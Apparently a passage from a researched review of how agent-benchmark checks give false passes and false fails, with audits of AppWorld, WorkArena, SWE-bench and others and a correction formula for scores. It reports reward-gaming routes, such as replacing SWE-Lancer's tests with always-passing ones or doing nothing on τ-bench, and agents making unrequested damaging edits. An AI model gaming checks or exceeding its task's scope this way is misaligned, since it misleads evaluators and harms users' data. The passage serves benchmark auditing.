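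| What the agent did | Correct? | Narrow check | Full check | Full check that allows Ana or Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned 101 to Ana | yes | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Assigned 101 to Ana and deleted 103 | no | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Assigned 101 to Ben | yes | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| Changed nothing | no | rejects | rejects | rejects |

The narrow check produces one false pass and one false fail. Reading the whole table removes the false pass but not the false fail, which arises because the check accepts only one name. Accepting either name would fix the false fail, but a narrow check would still accept the deletion. Zhu and colleagues include both repairs in their checklist for benchmark makers. They recommend that the expected result cover every state a successful agent could reach, and that the check also examine data the task gives no reason to touch. The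 reliability of the check in the last row depends on the task, because an agent that does nothing will pass whenever the right outcome is to leave the database unchanged.

Listing every valid state can be hard. One of Pysklo and colleagues' tasks tells the agent to find out when a colleague is free on Saturday evening and schedule an event then. If she has two free hours, several start times would satisfy the request, so the check has to test whether the start time meets a condition instead of comparing it with a single value.

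A state check is also limited to what the application stores. Bellibatlu and colleagues compared 34 tools in four benchmarks with the tools' descriptions and confirmed seven defects. In AgentDojo, another benchmark for agents that use tools, the tool for reserving a car repeats the end time in its confirmation message but doesn't save it, so comparing the stored data can't show whether the agent requested the right end time.

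### The audit of AppWorld and WorkArena

Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts in WorkArena's office tasks, but they reviewed only recorded failures, so they couldn't have found a false pass. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, looked for false passes in WorkArena and in AppWorld, where agents operate simulated versions of everyday apps such as Venmo and Spotify. The audit covered 48 AppWorld tasks built from 16 templates and 39 WorkArena tasks built from 13.

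Abrich edited each benchmark's own reference solution by hand and ran the edited version through the benchmark's normal actions. Some edits left out a step or changed a value. Others completed the task and then did something nobody had requested. In AppWorld, they repeated the last action that writes data, and in WorkArena, they filled in one extra form field. A separate program inspected the stored data before the benchmark's own check graded the result. This was necessary because repeating an action, such as moving a file to a folder it is already in, may change nothing.

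| Edit | AppWorld | WorkArena |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong work | rejected 168 of 168 | rejected 84 of 93; the other 9 were harmless |
| Unrequested change to stored data | accepted 6 of 15 | accepted 36 of 36 |

Each of the nine harmless omissions involved a field whose default was already the requested value. The checks also rejected all 118 runs that correctly completed a slightly different task, such as one with another recipient or amount. They were therefore good at detecting whether the agent had done the requested work.

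Abrich repeated the last action in all 48 AppWorld tasks, but in 33 of them the database recorded no further writes, which leaves the 15 in the table. The six that passed come from two templates. In one, the agent has to send Venmo payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The tests check which tables changed and whether older requests are intact, and they match each new request to a coworker's share. They don't count the new requests, so a run passes even if the agent asks the same coworker twice. In the other template, the agent adds songs to a queue, and the tests ignore repeats when they compare the songs. The tests for three other templates detected the repeated action.

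WorkArena's check for forms compares only the requested fields in the saved record with their expected values. It relies on a script in the web page to detect changes to other fields. In the 36 accepted runs, the agent entered the extra value in fields such as the category, the description, the assigned group or the plan for undoing a change. The benchmark ran its check once in each of these runs, after the agent had submitted the form.

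WorkArena's software normally runs the check after every step, so Abrich tested that too, twice for each of 12 fields. The check now stopped 16 of the 24 runs but gave full marks to the other eight. The result depended on the type of field and the order in which the agent filled it in. Abrich's explanation is that the evidence of a change exists only in the page and can disappear before the check reads it.

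The two checks left out three kinds of data. AppWorld's tests missed the number of new records in some tasks, and WorkArena's form check missed unrequested fields in the record that the agent had to create. The third kind is the state of other parts of an app. An agent that Abrich had run earlier on the song task also started playing music, and the tests didn't check the player. After reading WorkArena's code, a GitHub user reported a fourth gap, which is that the check for deleting a record would accept a run that also deleted unrelated records. The second row of the help-desk example shows this gap.

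Abrich's repairs are small. For each of the two AppWorld templates, Abrich added one condition that requires exactly the right number of new records, as AppWorld's guide for task writers already recommends. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicates and accepted the six correct runs. They also accepted all 13 earlier agent runs that had passed the original tests, including the one that started the music. For WorkArena, a modified check that kept its evidence outside the page rejected all 12 runs with an extra field and accepted the 12 correct ones. Comparing the saved record's other fields with their defaults might also work. Abrich suggests that benchmarks could compare the whole end state in every task. They could also publish how many planted errors each template's check catches.

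The acceptance counts aren't estimates of how often these benchmarks accept bad work. Abrich read the code of the checks before designing the edits, and in AppWorld tried only one side effect, repeating the last action. In WorkArena, 48 of the 84 planned comparisons could not be completed, and the rest cover two of the four kinds of form. Abrich runs a company that makes tools for checking whether automated actions had their intended effect, but the code and evidence are public, so others can recompute the counts.

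### Side effects in real agent runs

Agents also make such changes without anyone planting them. In AppWorld's published runs from 2024, Abrich found 249 that created a payment request. In 29 of them, the agent sent an identical request again, and in six of those the database ended up with two copies. Abrich suggests that agents may do this when they can't tell whether the first attempt worked. All 29 runs failed the tests anyway, so none of these duplicates led to a false pass. But better agents might make the same mistake in an otherwise correct run, and a few researchers train agents using AppWorld's verdicts as rewards. An agent trained on the payment template would earn the same reward with or without the duplicate.

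Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, found undeserved passes in unedited runs from EnterpriseOps-Gym, a simulated company with databases for customer service and IT support. In one task, an IT change needs an advisory board's approval, and the agent is supposed to stop there. The environment's check tests whether the agent reopened an incident and whether the change is still at the same stage. Khurdi instead compared the complete database before and after each run, and found damaging edits in 20 runs by three models. The environment's check had passed 18 of these runs, in which the agents had left the stage alone but edited something else, such as the change's description or implementation plan.

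Those three models' damaging runs were unusually likely to pass the check. Over the seven models for which Khurdi reports results on this task, the check passed 19 of 39 damaging runs. But across all the published runs of this task, it caught damage only in the field it read. It failed all 37 damaging runs that moved the change to another stage and passed all 21 that didn't.

Because Khurdi designed the tasks so that damage would be common, the results don't show how often agents cause it in ordinary work, but they do show how large an unrequested change can be. In one run of another task, an agent that was supposed to reassign certain customer cases also reassigned 189 others.

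### Why a full comparison rejects correct work

Comparing the whole database in every benchmark would close these gaps, but much of a database changes for reasons unrelated to the agent's judgement. Timestamps are the simplest case. Khurdi replayed identical actions on fresh copies of the database and found that only timestamp columns differed, so ignoring a short list of columns was enough. But agents don't repeat each other's actions exactly. If two agents create the same two records in a different order, the application may number them differently, and a comparison that includes the numbers will reject one agent's result. Other values vary by design. WorkArena gives each hardware form a fresh serial number, which invalidated 27 of Abrich's planned comparisons.

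Applications also create records automatically. A payment request in AppWorld produces a notification, and a shop may log each search or product view. A full comparison has to include these records in the expected state or ignore them. On a shared site, it could also fail an agent for another user's changes. WorkArena, for example, runs on a ServiceNow installation that several users can write to at once.

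Ignoring more data avoids these false fails but can cause the grader to miss real errors. A timestamp column is safe to ignore because it contains little information about what the agent did. Ignoring notifications would be riskier, since a duplicate notification is part of what makes a duplicate payment request annoying. If the grader ignores a whole table, the agent can delete everything in it and still pass.

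Some changes are harder to classify because the agent made them deliberately and they might be welcome. Khurdi's comparison counts edits to an incident's work notes as damage in the approval task. Rewriting the plan for a change that the board hasn't approved is clearly wrong, but a support worker might well leave a note explaining why the work has stopped. The agent that started the music is a similar case, because some people who ask for songs in a queue want to hear them right away, while others, such as those in a meeting, don't.

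### What a request rules out without saying so

A user who asks an agent to collect money for a dinner also expects it not to ask anyone twice, bill people who have already paid, cancel older requests or send money to strangers. The user doesn't state these conditions and couldn't list them all. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a version of this difficulty, which they called the frame problem, when they asked how a formal description of an action could state everything that the action leaves unchanged. In program specifications, a statement of what must stay the same is now called a "frame condition".

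Comparing the site's entire final state with the expected one avoids listing every forbidden change, because any difference counts as a failure. This rule is easy to program but stricter than what people mean. Someone who asks a colleague to file a document under "Taxes 2026" won't mind if the colleague has to create that folder first. The unstated condition is closer to "don't do anything else that I would object to", and a database doesn't record what the user would object to.

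Deleting the printer ticket is outside the set of permitted results even though the instruction doesn't mention printers. A competent reader would infer that, so a check that rejects the deletion doesn't make the task underspecified. A check that fails the agent for starting the music might make it underspecified, because competent readers could disagree about whether that is permitted. Most tasks will have side effects of both kinds, and the task's author has to decide whether to permit each one before seeing what agents do.

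Pysklo and colleagues' benchmark is an example of how these decisions can compound. Its reviewers deliberately made many instructions less explicit, for example by removing identifiers or adding similar records, and 123 of the 224 tasks have medium or high ambiguity. Yet an agent fails the whole task if it makes any change that the task's author neither expected nor chose to ignore. This resembles real work, where instructions are vague and mistakes have serious consequences, but the verdicts depend heavily on how well the task's author anticipated reasonable behaviour.

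Benchmark authors could instead write the conditions into the instruction, as SWE-Bench Pro does with its lists of requirements. In *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?*, jonathanpgabor objects to this for coding tasks, because a fair instruction might have to spell out details that a useful software developer would work out unaided, such as not writing files outside the project's folder. Similarly, adding "and don't ask anyone twice" to the dinner instruction would make the count clearly fair, but the task would no longer test whether the agent takes care without a reminder.

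Khurdi's scoring partly solves this problem, because it records damage separately from success. An agent fails the task if it does the wrong thing within its authority, and it causes damage if it makes an irreversible change outside the task's scope, even if it also did what the user wanted. Someone still has to write down what counts as damage for each task, but they can limit the list to changes that hardly anyone would defend, such as deleting other people's records, and leave out disputable ones, such as the music.

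## How audits look for faulty tasks, and what each one misses

Auditors can't examine everything, and what they choose to examine limits which faults they can find. A failed attempt is either a correct fail or a false fail, so researchers who review only failures never see wrong work that the check accepted. Researchers who review only passes never see good work that it rejected. The audits described so far had different starting points:

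| What the auditors started from | Audits | What stayed out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks or attempts that agents had failed | Miyai and colleagues, Gan and colleagues, Dong and colleagues | false passes |
| Attempts that had passed | Wang and colleagues (PatchDiff), Yu and colleagues (SWE-ABS), Yao and colleagues (TestJack), METR | false fails |
| Tasks that one model often failed | OpenAI, February 2026 | lenient tasks that the model always passed |
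| Tasks that an automated filter flagged | OpenAI, July 2026 | faults that the filter overlooked |
| Tasks, regardless of results | OpenAI, 2024; ServiceNow (WebArena Verified) | faults that the reviewers weren't looking for |

An audit that selects tasks because a model struggled with them can also miss some false fails. In February 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one Django task require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's later history. If o3 remembered similar details, some unfair tasks would have been missing from the 138 that OpenAI selected because o3 struggled with them.

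The filter that OpenAI used on SWE-Bench Pro may also miss some faulty tasks. It used models' attempts and failure traces as well as the tasks, and a lenient test that every model passes leaves no failure trace. People reviewed only the 286 tasks it flagged, not the other 445, so the estimate that 30% of the benchmark is broken could be too low.

### The questions behind SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's 2024 screening used a random sample, which avoids these gaps. The faults it could find depended instead on the questions annotators answered, which are in OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*.

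Annotators had to open the pull request with the original fix before they answered anything, so they had already seen a successful solution when they read the issue. They then graded whether an experienced engineer, who could see the code but couldn't ask for clarification, would know what a successful solution looks like. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes many benchmark faults to "solution fixation", the tendency of people who know one solution to treat its arbitrary choices as obvious. The paper applies the idea to benchmark authors, but it fits these annotators as well.

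OpenAI asked annotators whether all reasonable solutions would pass the tests, under the heading "False Negatives" (another name for false fails). It told them to look for function names, variable names and error messages that the tests use but the issue doesn't mention. The `get_annotation` test in pylint-4551 has this problem, but the task still passed the screening.

The best grade reads "The tests perfectly cover all possible solutions." Here "cover" means that the tests accept every valid solution, whereas in software testing it usually means that they exercise the code thoroughly. A test that called `kernS` on the formula from the issue and ignored the result would qualify for the best grade, because every correct repair would pass it, even though a repair that returned the wrong formula would pass too.

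As the kernS task showed, annotators didn't grade whether a wrong solution could pass. They could raise that problem only under a final yes-or-no question about any other reason to exclude the task, and the form doesn't mention easily gamed tests as a possible reason. "Verified" therefore means that three people found the issue clear enough and the tests fair enough to correct solutions, not that the tests catch incorrect ones.

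Descriptions of the label can make it sound broader than it is. According to SWE-bench's web page, the annotators made sure that "the test patches are correct", which many readers would take to include catching wrong answers. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) renames the question "Test Coverage Assessment", although a test can get the top grade with very little coverage in the usual sense.

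### How often reviewers agree

Oliva and colleagues also used OpenAI's published annotations to measure how well the annotators agreed. They kept OpenAI's line between acceptable and rejected grades and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. Alpha was 0.41 for the tests and 0.24 for the clarity of the issue (the paper also gives 0.21). Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before they rely on labels.

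If each annotator rejects one issue in five as unclear, two annotators choosing at random would disagree on 32% of the issues. With an alpha of 0.24, they would disagree on about 24%, and when one rejected an issue, the other would also reject it only about four times in ten. OpenAI's rule of taking the worst of three grades therefore removed many tasks that two of the three annotators would have kept.

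In a study by Oliva and colleagues, seven software engineering researchers spent a week studying OpenAI's annotations and agreeing on guidelines. They then labelled 840 tasks from SWE-Gym, a larger collection in the same format, with two people on each task. The labelling took seven weeks and about 882 hours. Weekly agreement between annotators, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 for clarity and from just below zero to 0.39 for the tests.

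They conclude that judgements of both clarity and the tests are inherently subjective. That is probably true of clarity, where competent readers can differ without either being mistaken. But their own results suggest that they disagreed about the tests because they didn't know some projects well enough. Agreement was unusually high in a week when many of the tasks came from a project they had already discussed in depth, and lowest when they reached SQLGlot, whose subject they didn't know well. A project's own developers might agree more often.

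They had a language model label each task three times and took the majority vote, which cost $5.10 per 1,000 tasks instead of an estimated $100,000. They report 67% accuracy at identifying the tasks that OpenAI's annotators had rejected. If this is ordinary accuracy over the whole sample, it is a poor result, because OpenAI rejected 68.3% of the sample and a program that rejected every task would do about as well. However, a tool can't reproduce the annotators' labels more consistently than the annotators themselves could.

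### Reviewing a benchmark with a checklist

Unlike task-by-task annotators, Zhu and colleagues reviewed how benchmarks work as a whole. Their checklist separates task validity from outcome validity. A benchmark has task validity when agents can succeed at a task if and only if they have the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. It has outcome validity when its check passes exactly the attempts that succeeded. A benchmark can fail either condition without failing the other. For example, an agent that copies the answer key produces the right outcome without having the ability.

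The checklist has 43 items. Ten cover task setup, including whether agents are isolated from the answers, whether the environment resets between tasks, and whether someone has run a solution that passes. Another 20 cover grading, though a benchmark only has to meet those that fit its grading method, and the last 13 cover reporting. Zhu and colleagues compiled the items from earlier research and 17 widely used benchmarks, then scored ten benchmarks, giving one point for each item satisfied. Seven of the ten had problems with task setup, seven with grading, and all ten with reporting. Where the checklist pointed to a fault, the researchers ran an experiment to measure it.

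The simplest experiment used an agent that does nothing. τ-bench is a benchmark in which agents handle customer service for an airline or a shop. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if the database is unchanged at the end. An agent that returns empty replies therefore scores 38%, while one based on GPT-4o scores 35%. The agent can pass a few more tasks if its reply contains certain text from the database, so an agent that also printed the entire database would reach 40%.

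Agents could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a software benchmark, by replacing its tests with ones that always pass. The tests were in a password-protected archive, but replacing a file in the archive doesn't require the password. KernelBench, which grades code for graphics processors, compared each program with a reference on random inputs. The inputs varied in value but not in shape or memory layout, so the benchmark overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

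Zhu and colleagues also found an error that made scores too low. In 13 of the 46 OSWorld tasks that use the Chrome browser, the check relied on details of live web pages that had since changed. This lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 points.

An annotator who read the SWE-Lancer tasks one at a time would probably not have thought to open the archive. The checklist also includes experiments that take almost no effort, such as running an agent that does nothing, which is possible on any benchmark. But an item such as "humans verified the test cases" applies to the whole benchmark, and the answer doesn't show what the humans looked for. Zhu and colleagues recommend manual verification and cite SWE-bench Verified as the example, although they also criticise its tests for accepting incorrect patches.

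### Language models as auditors

Some faults become visible only when someone compares a task's instruction with its evaluation script or reference solution. One of the 102 data-analysis tasks in ScienceAgentBench requires the agent to save a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecular structure. The evaluation script searches the file for one drug's ordinary name, "Foscarnet", so an agent that follows the instruction fails. In another task, the instruction names a file of heart recordings sampled 1,000 times a second, but the reference solution reads a file sampled 100 times a second. These faults remained even though nine subject experts had helped review the benchmark.

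Tu and colleagues used BenchGuard to find both faults. It gives a language model a task's instruction, reference solution, evaluation script and environment settings in a single prompt. The model works out what the task requires, then checks whether the reference solution is correct, whether the script measures what the instruction specifies, whether the instruction is complete and possible to carry out, and whether the environment has everything the task needs. Finally, it merges findings that one repair would fix. Each finding gets a severity, the model's confidence and one of 14 subcategories. The subcategories are grouped under four headings, one for each document.

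BenchGuard tells its model to assign a fault to the task instruction whenever it could belong to either the instruction or the reference solution, because Tu and colleagues think unstated assumptions usually originate in the instruction. A count of BenchGuard's findings by category would partly reflect that rule.

ScienceAgentBench's creators confirmed 12 of the faults that BenchGuard reported. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that this reveals little about how many faults BenchGuard missed, since it had produced the list. BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, offers a better test. Experts had independently re-reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17, and the researchers divided those revisions into 24 issues. Five models together identified 20 of the 24. The audit of all 50 tasks with all five models cost less than $15, or about six cents per task for each model.

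*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, by Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), describes a similar system in which the auditor is an agent that can open files and run commands, instead of receiving everything in one prompt. The researchers compared it with BenchGuard running on a single model, Claude Opus 4.6. In the table, recall is the share of known faults that the auditor found, and precision is the share of its reports that matched a known fault. Both count only exact matches.

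| Source of the known faults | Auditor | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 repairs by Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers | Automated Benchmark Auditing | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| 24 expert revisions to BIXBench | Automated Benchmark Auditing | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| the same 24 | BenchGuard, one model | 54.2% | 38.7% |
| 12 confirmed faults in ScienceAgentBench | Automated Benchmark Auditing | 83.3% | 40.7% |
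| the same 12 | BenchGuard, one model | 83.3% | not reported |

The Terminal-Bench 2 result is the most informative, because the maintainers of that benchmark of command-line tasks made their repairs without seeing the audit. The precision figures are probably too low, because a report that matches nothing on the list may still describe a real fault that the experts overlooked. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues checked 11 such reports on Terminal-Bench 2 by hand and judged eight correct.

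They then used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. The share was 14.1% for coding benchmarks, 20.6% for tool-use benchmarks, and above 40% for medicine and safety benchmarks. These figures count faults the model reported, without a person confirming each one, so false reports raise them and missed faults lower them.

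The severity scale may also miss tests that accept wrong answers. A major fault makes the task unsolvable, and a minor fault is one that an agent with enough expertise can overcome. A test that accepts wrong answers fits neither definition because it makes the task easier. The auditor does have a category for such tests, but its severity grades, like the 2024 questions, are designed for faults that make tasks too hard.

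The auditor classed both SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had used as examples in February, pylint-4551 and sympy-18199, as major faults. It did not search the web or look at the projects' history. It may have remembered the original pull requests from training, but it wouldn't have needed to, because an auditor can see that the name `get_annotation` is in the test and missing from the issue.

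Weak tests are harder to find by reading, because the auditor has to imagine a wrong solution that would pass. Seeing real attempts helps. One model's recall on ScienceAgentBench rose from 83.3% to 91.7% (one more fault out of 12) when it could see an agent's program and its graded output. Tu and colleagues report mixed results on BIXBench, though.

### Submitting results whose correctness is known

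An auditor can also skip the reading and test the check directly by submitting results that should pass and results that should fail. Abrich did this by hand for WorkArena and AppWorld. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did it mechanically on a larger scale for *Veritas*, their system that writes checks for tasks that don't have any, because they first needed to know which existing checks they could trust for comparison.

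For a task with a reference solution made up of separate actions, they generate four kinds of submission. The invented help desk from the previous section, where the user asked the agent to assign the refund ticket to someone in billing, can illustrate them:

- The reference assigns ticket 101 to Ana and must pass.
- The no-op changes nothing and must fail.
- An equivalent adds something harmless, such as looking up ticket 102 first, and must pass.
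- A near-miss leaves out one action or changes one value slightly, such as assigning ticket 102 instead of 101, and must fail.

They also test whether the set of submissions is thorough enough to show that a condition in the check matters. Deleting that condition should change the verdict on at least one submission. A person examines every unexpected verdict and decides whether the submission or the check is at fault. They ran the full procedure on τ²-bench and SWE-bench Verified, and shorter versions elsewhere.

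| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Tasks with a confirmed fault | What exposed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline and banking | 146 | 57 | a near-miss or a no-op passed |
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 | a wrong result passed or a correct one failed |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 | the reference patch passed with a piece missing |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 | a damaged output passed |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 39 | 3 | a damaged output passed |

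τ²-bench is the successor to τ-bench. In 33 of the 57 weak tasks, the check rejects the no-op but accepts at least one near-miss, and on average it catches only 53% of them. In the other 24 the reference solution makes no changes to the database, so doing nothing matches it. For 23 of these, nothing else counts towards the score and the no-op gets full marks. This is the weakness that Zhu and colleagues had measured in the original τ-bench.

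Zhang and colleagues report 6 faulty tasks among the 66 in Terminal-Bench 4.0, but they could test only 33. On the other 33, the reference solution failed, gave no verdict, or couldn't run in their setup. The faulty tasks are therefore 18% of those tested, compared with 9% of the full benchmark.

The Terminal-Bench study also shows why someone has to examine unexpected results. The researchers produced 133 altered results by cutting the reference script short or damaging its output, for example by multiplying a number by 1.1. The official tests accepted 44 of them, of which ten were false passes. The other 34 still met every requirement of the task, in some cases because the cut had removed only a line that prints a message.

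Zhang and colleagues removed one block of changes at a time from each reference patch and counted a task as faulty if any of the reduced patches still got full marks. The DeepSWE figure is less certain because this method treats every reduced patch as incomplete. A reference patch can contain changes that the task statement never requested, such as a documentation update, and a solution without them would be correct.

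Agents' Last Exam has a separate evaluation program for each task, so its audit began with a model reading the code. The model reported 723 suspected faults, and a second model, told to reject anything doubtful, kept 158. The researchers ran test cases for 70 of these, which confirmed 36 faults and ruled out two. The other 32 were inconclusive, nearly always because the reference solution didn't get full marks. The suspected faults that the second model kept were therefore usually real when they could be tested, but it may also have rejected real ones. One program accepts a medical survival analysis in which random numbers replace the survival times. Another gives zero to a standard way of writing commands for a computing cluster.

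Most of the confirmed faults across these benchmarks are false passes, partly because of the submissions the audits used. No τ²-bench check rejected an equivalent, but each equivalent was just the reference solution plus a harmless extra step. Adding such steps can't produce other kinds of correct result, such as assigning the refund ticket to Ben, who also works in billing. For SWE-bench Verified, Zhang and colleagues used only the reference patch, an empty patch and the reference patch with a line removed. A test that requires the name `get_annotation` handles all three correctly, though it would reject a correct patch that used another name. They found 138 of 140 tasks sound by this standard, and describe passing as necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy check.

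The same method works on model judges. One judge grades all 500 MCP-Atlas tasks by comparing each answer with a list of facts. Given identical input twice, at the setting meant to remove randomness, the judge changed its verdict on 72 tasks. It rejected a correct paraphrase on 47. Its instructions allow numbers to be off by up to 5%, but it failed values 4% off on 100 tasks and passed values 6% off on 40.

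### Three audits of SWE-Bench Pro

Several independent audits of SWE-Bench Pro disagree about its main flaw. The February 2026 audit *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found many lenient tests. Datacurve, which makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE, did another audit. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 tasks and had a language model judge whether each patch really solved the problem.

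| | *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* | Datacurve | OpenAI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 100 random tasks | attempts at 30 random tasks | 286 tasks flagged by a filter, out of 731 |
| Judge | Claude, with a human author | a language model | agents with a researcher; separately, five engineers per task |
| Too lenient | the most common fault | wrong patches accepted 8.5% of the time | main fault in 4.1% (agents) or 9.4% (engineers) of the benchmark |
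| Too strict | also found | correct patches rejected 24% of the time | one of the four fault categories |

The February audit used a method that its author had developed to find lenient tests in Terminal-Bench 2, and the search for strict tests was a late addition. Because it audited tasks, it counted a test as lenient if the test left part of the task statement unchecked, whether or not any agent had taken advantage of that. SWE-Bench Pro's long lists of requirements contain many unchecked items. The post describes both lenient tests and "requirements inflation", its name for the untested items in those lists, as the most common issue. These are nearly the same fault, because anyone who finds an untested requirement can blame either the list or the tests.

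Datacurve counted wrong verdicts on real patches. A lenient test adds to that count only when an agent submits a patch with the specific error the test misses, while a test that requires an unguessable name rejects nearly every good patch. This difference alone could make overly strict tests account for more wrong verdicts than lenient ones. OpenAI's filter looked at failures, which also makes strict tests more likely to be found, and its engineers' count of lenient tests includes only tasks where leniency was the most common label.

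Thirty tasks is also a small sample. Datacurve had 900 attempts, but each task's tests graded 30 of them, so one unfair test can spoil all 30 results. The 24% could easily have been several points higher or lower with a different sample of tasks. A commenter on the February post reports auditing the entire benchmark and finding 15–24% of its tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests, which is compatible with OpenAI's estimate.

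OpenAI's two reviews can be compared more directly because they examined the same 286 tasks. The engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' fault categories in 74% of cases. Some of that overlap would occur by chance, since there are only four main categories and the engineers often gave a task more than one label. The engineers found more broken tasks, 249 to the agents' 200. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the agent review was conservative and undercounted tasks with several faults.

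Another possible reason is that the surrounding code settles an ambiguity in some of the extra 49 tasks. The agents could search the project, but the engineers formed their first opinion without it. The engineers also saw only tasks that the filter had flagged. Without some sound tasks mixed in, OpenAI can't tell how often they would call a sound task broken.

Datacurve's method found that DeepSWE accepted wrong patches 0.3% of the time and rejected correct ones 1.1% of the time. TestJack, which runs new tests against patches that passed, refuted 43.5% of the passes on the same benchmark, and Zhang and colleagues found 36 tasks where part of the reference patch could be missing. These figures have different bases, and TestJack requires a patch to satisfy every line of the task statement, but differences in counting are unlikely to explain so large a gap. A judge reading a patch can miss an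 error that running the code on the right input would reveal. Datacurve also had a reason to welcome low error rates.

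## What faulty checks do to scores and rankings

The audits disagree about how often checks give wrong verdicts, but it takes only a little algebra to turn an error rate into an effect on the score. Let θ (theta) be the agent's true success rate, the share of tasks on which its work is correct. Let *t* be the chance that the check passes correct work, and *f* the chance that it passes wrong work. A perfect check has *t* = 1 and *f* = 0. The reported score *S* adds up the correct work that passes and the wrong work that passes:

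*S* = *t*θ + *f*(1 − θ)

Solving for the true success rate gives

θ = (*S* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Suppose an agent scores 80% under a check that passes 90% of correct work and 10% of wrong work. Then θ = (0.80 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.875. On 800 tasks, the verdicts would be:

| | Passed | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct work | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Wrong work | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 640 | 160 | 800 |

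The check fails one in ten correct results and passes one in ten incorrect ones. Because the agent produced seven times as many correct results as incorrect ones, false failures outnumber false passes, and the score is 7.5 points too low.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the formula fails when *t* equals *f*. The test then comes out positive equally often for the sick and the healthy, so its results contain no information about the disease and the formula divides by zero. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to language models that grade answers.

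False passes and false fails cancel when there are equally many of them, which happens at θ = *f* / (*f* + 1 − *t*). For the check above, that is 50%. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, so the errors cancel at 75%. The judge overstates a model's score if the true score is below 75% and understates it if the true score is higher. A benchmark can therefore overstate the scores of weak agents one year and understate those of strong agents the next, even if the check stays the same. The errors also make agents look more alike, because they multiply the true gap between two agents by *t* − *f*. A gap of 10 points would show up as 8 points under the check above and 6 under the judge.

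Even when the errors cancel out in the overall score, individual verdicts can be wrong. Under the first check, an agent with a true success rate of 50% would score exactly 50%, but one in ten of its passes would be false. Training a model on these verdicts would reward those false passes and penalise just as many good results. Scores for groups of tasks could also be wrong. If the false fails were mostly on large changes and the false passes on small ones, the benchmark would exaggerate how much the agent struggles with large changes.

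The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of *t* and *f*. If *t* were 0.85 in the first example, the true success rate would be 93%, and if it were 0.95, it would be 82%. The same uncertainty about *f* only moves the answer between 87% and 88%. For a strong agent, it is therefore most important to estimate how often the check rejects correct work. This takes a lot of human grading. In one of Lee and colleagues' settings, people would have to grade about 200 results to reduce the uncertainty to a range of 10 points, even if the judge had graded an unlimited number of other results.

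### What each percentage is a share of

Few of the audits estimated *t* or *f*. Reviewing passes shows what share of the passes is wrong, and reviewing failures shows what share of the failures is wrong. These shares can be very different from the check's error rates. In the table above, *f* is 10%, but only 10 of the 640 passes (1.6%) are wrong. The check rejects 10% of correct work, but 70 of the 160 failures (44%) are wrong. Using 44% in the formula as the share of correct work rejected would give a true success rate of 152%.

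The audits' own figures are easier to use. If *a* is the share of passes that are wrong and *b* is the share of failures that are wrong, the true success rate is

θ = *S*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *S*)*b*

Dong, Ma and colleagues found that eight of 57 failed attempts on OSWorld, or 14%, were false fails. At that rate, correcting the false fails of an agent that scored 70% and had no false passes would raise its score by 4.2 points, to 74.2%. The check would therefore have rejected 4.2 of every 74.2 correct results, or about 6%.

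The SWE-ABS results need the same care. The top agent, TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code, originally passed 394 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and Yu and colleagues' strengthened tests rejected 83 of those patches. The 83 can be expressed in three ways:

| Compared with | Number | The 83 rejected patches as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 500 | 16.6% |
| Patches that passed the original tests | 394 | 21.1% |
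| Wrong patches | 189 | 43.9% |

The first row is the drop in the score. The second, 21%, corresponds to the paper's headline claim that about one in five "solved" patches is wrong. The last is *f*, the share of this agent's wrong patches that the original tests would have let through, and it is nearly half. Using 21% as *f* would put the agent's true success rate at about 73% instead of 62.2%.

The last row assumes that the strengthened tests are right and that the original tests rejected no correct patches. OpenAI's findings on the same benchmark make the second assumption doubtful. If some of the 106 patches that failed originally were correct, there were fewer than 189 wrong patches, and *f* was higher than 44%.

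OpenAI's February 2026 figures, 59.4% of the audited tasks and 16.4% of the full benchmark, measure how many tasks are faulty, not how many verdicts are wrong. Neither figure can be subtracted from a score, because a faulty task produces a wrong verdict only if the fault affects how an agent's submission is graded. For example, unfair tests don't lower the score of an agent that would have failed the task anyway.

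### Scores above the ceiling

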